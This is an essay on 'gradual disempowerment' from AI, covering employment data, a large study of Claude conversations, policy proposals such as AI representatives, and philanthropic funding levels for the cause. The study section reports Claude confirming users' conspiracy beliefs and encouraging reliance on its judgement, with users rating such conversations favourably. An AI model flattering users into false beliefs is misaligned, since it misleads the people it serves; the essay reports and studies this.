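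The number measures a real change but doesn't show what caused it. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The result also depends on assuming that growth from 2005 to 2019 would otherwise have continued. Comparing industries gives better evidence about the cause. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use was widespread, but it barely changed across the whole economy. Even so, these industries may also be the ones that hired too many people during the pandemic. A useful grant would pay economists to compare firms with similar pandemic hiring and borrowing costs but different levels of AI use.

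Better data on what causes changes in employment still wouldn't measure people's influence. Someone who never got a job as a junior analyst can still vote, and may have found other work with just as much bargaining power. People can also keep their jobs but lose influence, if they spend their workdays approving decisions they can't realistically change. A government that looked only at employment figures might miss this entirely.

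The distinction also affects which remedy to choose. Irwin and Brown cite Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, who wants the government to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Sperling argues that tight job markets give workers options and better wages. These jobs would help people, and a carer whom families need has more leverage than someone living on government payments. But a government that funds the jobs from AI revenue could still stop funding them, so workers would regain only part of their bargaining power.

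### What researchers found in chatbot conversations

The largest empirical study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026), looks at individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The study looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

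One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would fail it only when the human chose "severe".

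The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a user's belief in an elaborate conspiracy. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers also found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018%, signs that users had acted against their own values. They think both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

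In a separate set of conversations where users had left feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The kind of person who leaves feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more. Users also rated the worrying conversations more favorably than average, so a company that trains its models on user ratings could make the problem worse.

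None of these rates measures gradual disempowerment. A person could see the world accurately, act on their own values and still have no say in the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection. They propose that before AI replaces workers, teams of people and AIs may outcompete people working alone, and that if those teams' work reflects the AI's values more than the people's, important work will drift away from what people want. Their data don't test this hypothesis.

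Companies could act on the study by tracking the same rates for each new model and training the next one to lower them. Others want to teach users to resist the patterns that Sharma and colleagues describe, and *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches the goals of an AI-literacy course to those patterns. The author made the match after reading their study, and calls it "plausible but speculative" that knowing how AI works protects people from treating it as an authority or a partner. A randomised trial of the course would be cheap and would provide evidence on whether the course works, though only on individual behaviour.

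### Greenblatt's three preferences

Greenblatt doubts that the risk is as large as those warning about it think, but he gives the clearest ranking of ways to reduce it. His first choice is a rule requiring AI companies to let outsiders retrain and align their models. Several firms could then sell versions of the same underlying model and compete over how faithfully each version served its user. Greenblatt compares this to Chromium, the software that many web browsers share. Independent inspectors would check that the companies provided real access, or trusted third parties would hold the models and provide access themselves. A separate safeguard would block uses such as designing biological weapons. A funder could now pay for a draft law, a technical standard, and a trial using a model that anyone can already download.

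One commenter objected that AI companies get their power from their profits and from keeping stronger models for themselves, and that retraining access changes neither. Another replied that competition between sellers could lower prices and profits. Greenblatt also wants companies to release models more often, which would narrow the gap between public and internal models.

His second choice is to give every person an AI representative, a system that advises them and acts in their interests. It could invest their savings as well as anyone else's, and warn them when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government. His third is to raise public awareness, through transparency and demonstrations of what AI can do, so that people bargain while they still have power.

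Greenblatt ranks several popular ideas lower. Spreading AI through the economy already attracts enormous commercial investment, so he doubts that philanthropists would add much. He thinks campaigning for redistribution and democracy is good but likely to achieve less per unit of effort at present. He considers theories of civilisational alignment very difficult to develop, and would rather leave them to trustworthy AI advisers. Douglas guesses that people will have to wait for aligned early AGIs to solve that problem, but thinks it can't hurt to try sooner. If people need such a theory to build institutions that keep the advisers loyal, though, leaving the work to the advisers means they will be in use before the theory exists.

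### Whether a representative would be strong enough

Kulveit's post on AI representatives replies directly to this kind of proposal. He thinks such representatives would help at the margin, but companies and governments would have them too, and could afford better ones. Today people do a company's thinking, so an ordinary person suing it can sometimes outsmart them. Kulveit expects a cheap personal AI to lose to a corporate one with far more computing power. Even if every AI were equally capable, a company's AIs could share information and pursue one plan, while millions of personal AIs would serve people who want different things. He concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

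A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that while AI is still weak, skilled corporate lawyers and officials will use it better than ordinary people do. By the time AI is so good that the user's skill no longer matters, the commenter said, ordinary people may already have lost their leverage. The commenter also asked what a representative could do for a worker who has been replaced by robots and has nothing left to bargain with. Someone else replied that the powerful are not a single group, and that rival parties and companies would fight over any attempt to capture the representatives, which might protect them.

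Greenblatt's proposal assumes that people get AI representatives early, while they still have votes, savings and jobs to use as leverage. Under that assumption it holds up against much of the criticism, because good advice helps people use the leverage they have, though it can't replace leverage they have lost. A field trial could go further than the ACS bargaining experiments by giving randomly chosen tenants an AI representative for disputes with landlords who have stronger ones, then comparing their outcomes with those of tenants who had no such help. If the tenants with representatives did no better, funders would have good reason to move their money to work on rules that limit the stronger side.

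### AI that works with people

Douglas also wants more AI that complements workers instead of replacing them, and suggests benchmarks that measure how well a person and an AI perform together, better interfaces for joint work, and more research on how using AI affects people. Greenblatt asked why this would help if full automation follows soon anyway. Douglas replied that the period when a person with an AI outperforms the AI alone is especially valuable for doing useful work, so it is worth extending. Good alternatives could also draw some investment away from fully autonomous agents, which developers may be building partly because they are an easy target to aim at.

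Greenblatt was not persuaded. He argued that the best way to make AI more helpful to workers is probably to make it more capable in general, which also brings their replacement closer, and that a more useful product attracts more money to the whole industry. He thought any delay would be tiny. Douglas accepted that the work could make the problem worse in some ways, and didn't claim it was the most important thing to fund.

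Greenblatt has the stronger case on productivity tools, which companies will build without charitable funding. His objection is much weaker for tests of whether an AI leaves its users dependent or misinformed. Douglas suspects that companies don't care enough to develop such tests themselves, but would take easy steps to improve their scores if someone else developed them.

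## How much funders already spend on it

A historical study or a one-year pilot in one government agency would cost little by the standards of AI safety funding. Some of this work may already have a funder. The easiest funding to trace goes to ACS, the group that led the 2025 paper. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $706,000 for ACS, about 2% of a $34.33 million round.

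ACS could count on only $400,000 of this. The other $306,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too.

### What the grants to ACS were for

Twelve evaluators took part in the 2025 round, with six in a Main Track and three each in tracks on freedom and fairness. They estimated how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant at each level of funding, so an evaluator might rate a group's first $100,000 very highly and its fifth $100,000 hardly at all. Tallinn similarly estimated how much to defer to each evaluator. Software turned these estimates into grants, and Tallinn made some final adjustments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) noted of an earlier round that the system favours projects that excite at least one evaluator, so a large grant need not mean that the evaluators agreed.

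In ACS's case, the Freedom Track accounted for $689,000, the Main Track for $17,000 and the Fairness Track for nothing. The Freedom Track's large share may not reflect support for work on gradual disempowerment in particular. One of its three evaluators, Zvi Mowshowitz, takes the risk very seriously, but SFF published only the total for each track, so his own recommendation isn't public. The same three evaluators also gave about $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for its work on misalignment, so they weren't choosing only projects about human freedom.

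The Main Track's $17,000 is just as hard to interpret. In an earlier version of the process, the software handed out money from each evaluator in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). If the 2025 version did the same, Main Track evaluators who liked ACS may have given it little because the Freedom Track had already covered most of what they thought it needed.

SFF gave the money as general support, so ACS could also spend it on its other work. The earlier grants in the table show how much this matters. The table draws on the 2022 and 2023 announcements and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and the 2022 total comes from the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

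| SFF round | For ACS | Whole round | ACS's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | $425,000 | $8.1 million | 5% |
| Second half of 2023 | $243,500 | $18.8 million | 1.3% |
| 2024 | $64,000 | $19.0 million | 0.3% |
| 2025 | $706,000 | $34.3 million | 2% |

Most of the 2023 sum, $231,500, came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate process that Tallinn also helped to finance.

ACS's funding rose elevenfold in the first round after the paper appeared, probably in part because of the paper. But ACS received a larger share of the money in 2022, more than two years before the paper, when SFF was clearly funding something broader. The $706,000 is therefore the most SFF could have recommended for ACS's work on gradual disempowerment in 2025, and the true figure is probably lower.

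It may also be out of date. In its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, with the main results due in September 2026 and the rest in November. It added a round of $2–4 million for human self-enhancement, including intelligence enhancement, partly so that people can keep pace with AI economically. That is a response to gradual disempowerment, whether or not the applicants use the term. The Freedom Track is less closely related to gradual disempowerment. Its objectives are free speech, other individual liberties and the sovereignty of self-governing territories, and Kulveit and colleagues don't expect formal protections like these to be enough on their own.

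### What Coefficient Giving pays for

Coefficient Giving spends far more than SFF. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The 2026 total was on track to pass $1 billion, including $352 million in August.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that does alignment research. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution was founded in June 2026 and that the grant was announced in July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The unconditional part alone is 270 times the $400,000 that ACS could count on from SFF in 2025. Resolution's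 money will presumably last several years, so the annual gap is smaller, but still very large.

Work on gradual disempowerment wouldn't necessarily appear in those totals, because much of it is economics, political science and policy. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited projects that help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A project on gradual disempowerment could qualify if the applicant argued convincingly that people's loss of influence would be catastrophic. That case would be harder to make for a project about a future in which people are powerless but live comfortably.

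Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to start new AI safety organisations, is also broad. *About Project Tailwind* says the team wants research, technologies and institutions that help humanity deal with the risks of advanced AI, and compares what is missing to aviation's incident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Someone could reasonably propose an independent auditor of human oversight in government. But a broad invitation is much weaker evidence of funding than a grant, and the same grantmaking head expects to keep turning down good proposals in favour of the most important bets.

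Coefficient Giving already funds some relevant work that isn't labelled as gradual disempowerment. It recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Epoch's expansion includes new programmes on the economics of AI. Epoch would be an obvious candidate to track AI's share of GDP, but most people would still count the grant as spending on forecasting.

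Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has also explained why it doesn't spend more on American democracy. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that it does spend on a flourishing United States, but that the area is less neglected than others. The same reasoning could count against funding work on gradual disempowerment, if protecting people's influence mostly means supporting elections, courts and a free press. Advocates can answer that existing democracy groups defend voters against fraud, censorship and autocrats, and that few of them are preparing for a state that no longer needs its voters' labour or taxes. That answer is fair, but it narrows the cause, so advocates who give it can't include every threat to democracy when estimating the size of the problem.

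### How the total grows with the definition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, has funded closely related work. Its grant program *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* offered up to $4 million and funded 13 projects. The institute reviewed applications in July and October 2024, months before Kulveit and colleagues posted the paper that gave gradual disempowerment its name.

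Much of the call reads like a summary of the later argument. It warned that AI could permanently leave most people "economically irrelevant and politically impotent". Its suggested topics included AI assistants loyal to individuals, ways for people to keep their agency when their labour has no value, and new ways to find out what the public wants. It said that projects likely to transfer power to AI systems would probably not be compelling.

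The projects it funded are more mixed. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, is building simulations to test defences against AI-driven manipulation of public debate, which bears directly on how people could lose influence over culture. Formation Research is studying how power structures could become permanently fixed. The Center for AI Safety is using its grant to seek research on safeguards that users can't strip out of downloadable models, and another project will advise American agencies on antitrust and national security. The last two may be good grants, but they have much less to do with AI replacing people.

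A strict count might include only part of ACS's $706,000. Adding the whole Future of Life Institute programme could bring the total to $4.7 million. SFF's 2025 list has further candidates, including the AI & Democracy Foundation ($195,000), the Meaning Alignment Institute ($149,000) and the Plurality Institute ($100,000). Each works on some aspect of self-government or keeping technology in line with people's values. These three would add $444,000.

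Adding these sums overstates annual spending, because they cover different years and the $4 million is a maximum for projects lasting up to three years. Leaving out other foundations, universities and governments understates it. The total is good enough to show that spending clearly connected to the problem is small, but too rough to calculate an exact fraction of what misalignment receives.

Gradual disempowerment work competes for funding with policy advocacy as well as with misalignment work. In the same SFF round, four groups that campaign on AI policy or promote AI legislation (the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project) received $3.3 million in total, nearly five times as much as ACS. By that measure, policy advocacy is less neglected than gradual disempowerment. Advocacy may still be the better use of money, because somebody has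 to get an AI tax or a rule requiring human approval through a legislature. SFF's mostly American and British grants may also make advocacy look better funded than it is, since Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists policy work and advocacy in many important countries as a large gap.

### Whether the gap is large enough

A funder who accepts Davidson's tenfold gap and a fifth of the tractability should favour gradual disempowerment only if it receives less than a fiftieth of misalignment's funding. If Coefficient Giving's technical programme stands in for misalignment, the thresholds are:

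2025: $351 million / 50 = about $7 million

2026: $1 billion / 50 = $20 million

The $4.7 million count is below both thresholds. The funder would have to count much more loosely to reverse the result, for example by including all of Epoch's grant, which averages about $23 million a year.

Coefficient Giving's figure is a poor stand-in for total spending on misalignment. It includes security and fieldbuilding, some of which has little to do with misalignment, and it leaves out other funders and whatever AI companies spend on alignment. Company spending is probably the larger omission. Resolution describes its $160 million as a way to get closer to an even footing with the leading AI companies, which suggests that those companies spend a great deal. Including company spending would raise the thresholds and make gradual disempowerment look even more neglected.

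The thresholds also nearly tripled in a year without anyone learning anything new about gradual disempowerment. As more money goes to misalignment, the next dollar there should buy less, which makes other work relatively more attractive. This may be the best argument from neglectedness in late 2026, and it doesn't depend on which grants count as work on gradual disempowerment.

This argument assumes that doubling the effort on misalignment research yields the same returns as before. Resolution disputes that, arguing that the best AI systems can now make real progress on alignment theory, so a nonprofit can turn money into research by buying computing power as well as by hiring people. If so, funders may be responding to better opportunities, and the next dollar for misalignment could do as much good as it would have in 2025. Fewer projects on gradual disempowerment could use money this way,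 although ACS's experiments on bargaining between AIs could.

### Money, grantmakers and founders

Much more money may be coming. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger said that spending a tenth of this each year would provide roughly $40 billion a year across all causes. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the next wave of safety funding to the two listings. Anthropic has since gone public, as *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) noted in late November.

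Spending 0.1% of that $40 billion on gradual disempowerment would provide $40 million a year, more than 50 times SFF's 2025 recommendation for ACS. A funder planning a multi-year programme therefore can't assume the problem will stay as neglected as it is now. The new donors might take an interest, since Anthropic researchers have already published work on disempowerment with two people who co-wrote the 2025 paper. But these donors' fortunes come from AI companies, and some of the proposed remedies, such as taxing AI revenue, would reduce the value of those companies. Donors without such holdings therefore have a reason to fund the tax research.

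The funding could also fall. Chen first asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, are also heavily exposed to AI. SFF and Coefficient Giving might then have to cut back together, which would be hard on a new field with few other supporters. Another commenter thought that funding might matter much less after such a crash. This is plausible for gradual disempowerment, since a crash would probably slow the replacement of workers and give people longer to respond.

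Coefficient Giving says that staff time is currently the main limit on doing more. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that there were only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world and that they would soon direct more than $1 billion a year, or roughly $17–33 million each. The Future of Life Institute expected its power-concentration projects to cost $100,000–500,000. A grantmaker who made only $300,000 grants would have to make between 55 and 110 a year to direct that much money.

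Most of the projects that researchers have proposed on gradual disempowerment are small, which puts them at a disadvantage when grantmakers are short of time. A grantmaker can support the expansion of a lab they already know in about the time it takes to investigate a historian's proposal on rentier states, so the historian may go unfunded even if everyone agrees that the study is worth the money. Coefficient Giving has been moving toward larger grants, and most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for catastrophic risks came in 2026.

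Funders can get round this by letting other people choose grants, as Tallinn does with SFF's evaluators. On Manifund, a funding platform that Chen founded, regrantors make their own decisions and can process grants within days, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform, lets donors defer to evaluators, who receive 2% of the money that donors allocate to them. A foundation that wanted to explore gradual disempowerment could give one knowledgeable person a budget of, say, $2 million and publish the results after a year. This would take far less staff time than setting up a programme.

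Delegation doesn't help if nobody applies. Coefficient Giving's staff say that most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. They call top talent "the bottleneck to progress". Douglas received seven plans, which fits their account, although that is a reasonable start for a field a few months old, given that the writers had no promise of money.

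ACS had the opposite problem with its bargaining experiments, which had researchers but too little money. More funding would help a group like that immediately. To support work beyond the few existing groups, a funder would probably have to find a capable person and persuade them to start something. Coefficient Giving does this for other AI risks. It recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, and the approval came 12 days after their first conversation.
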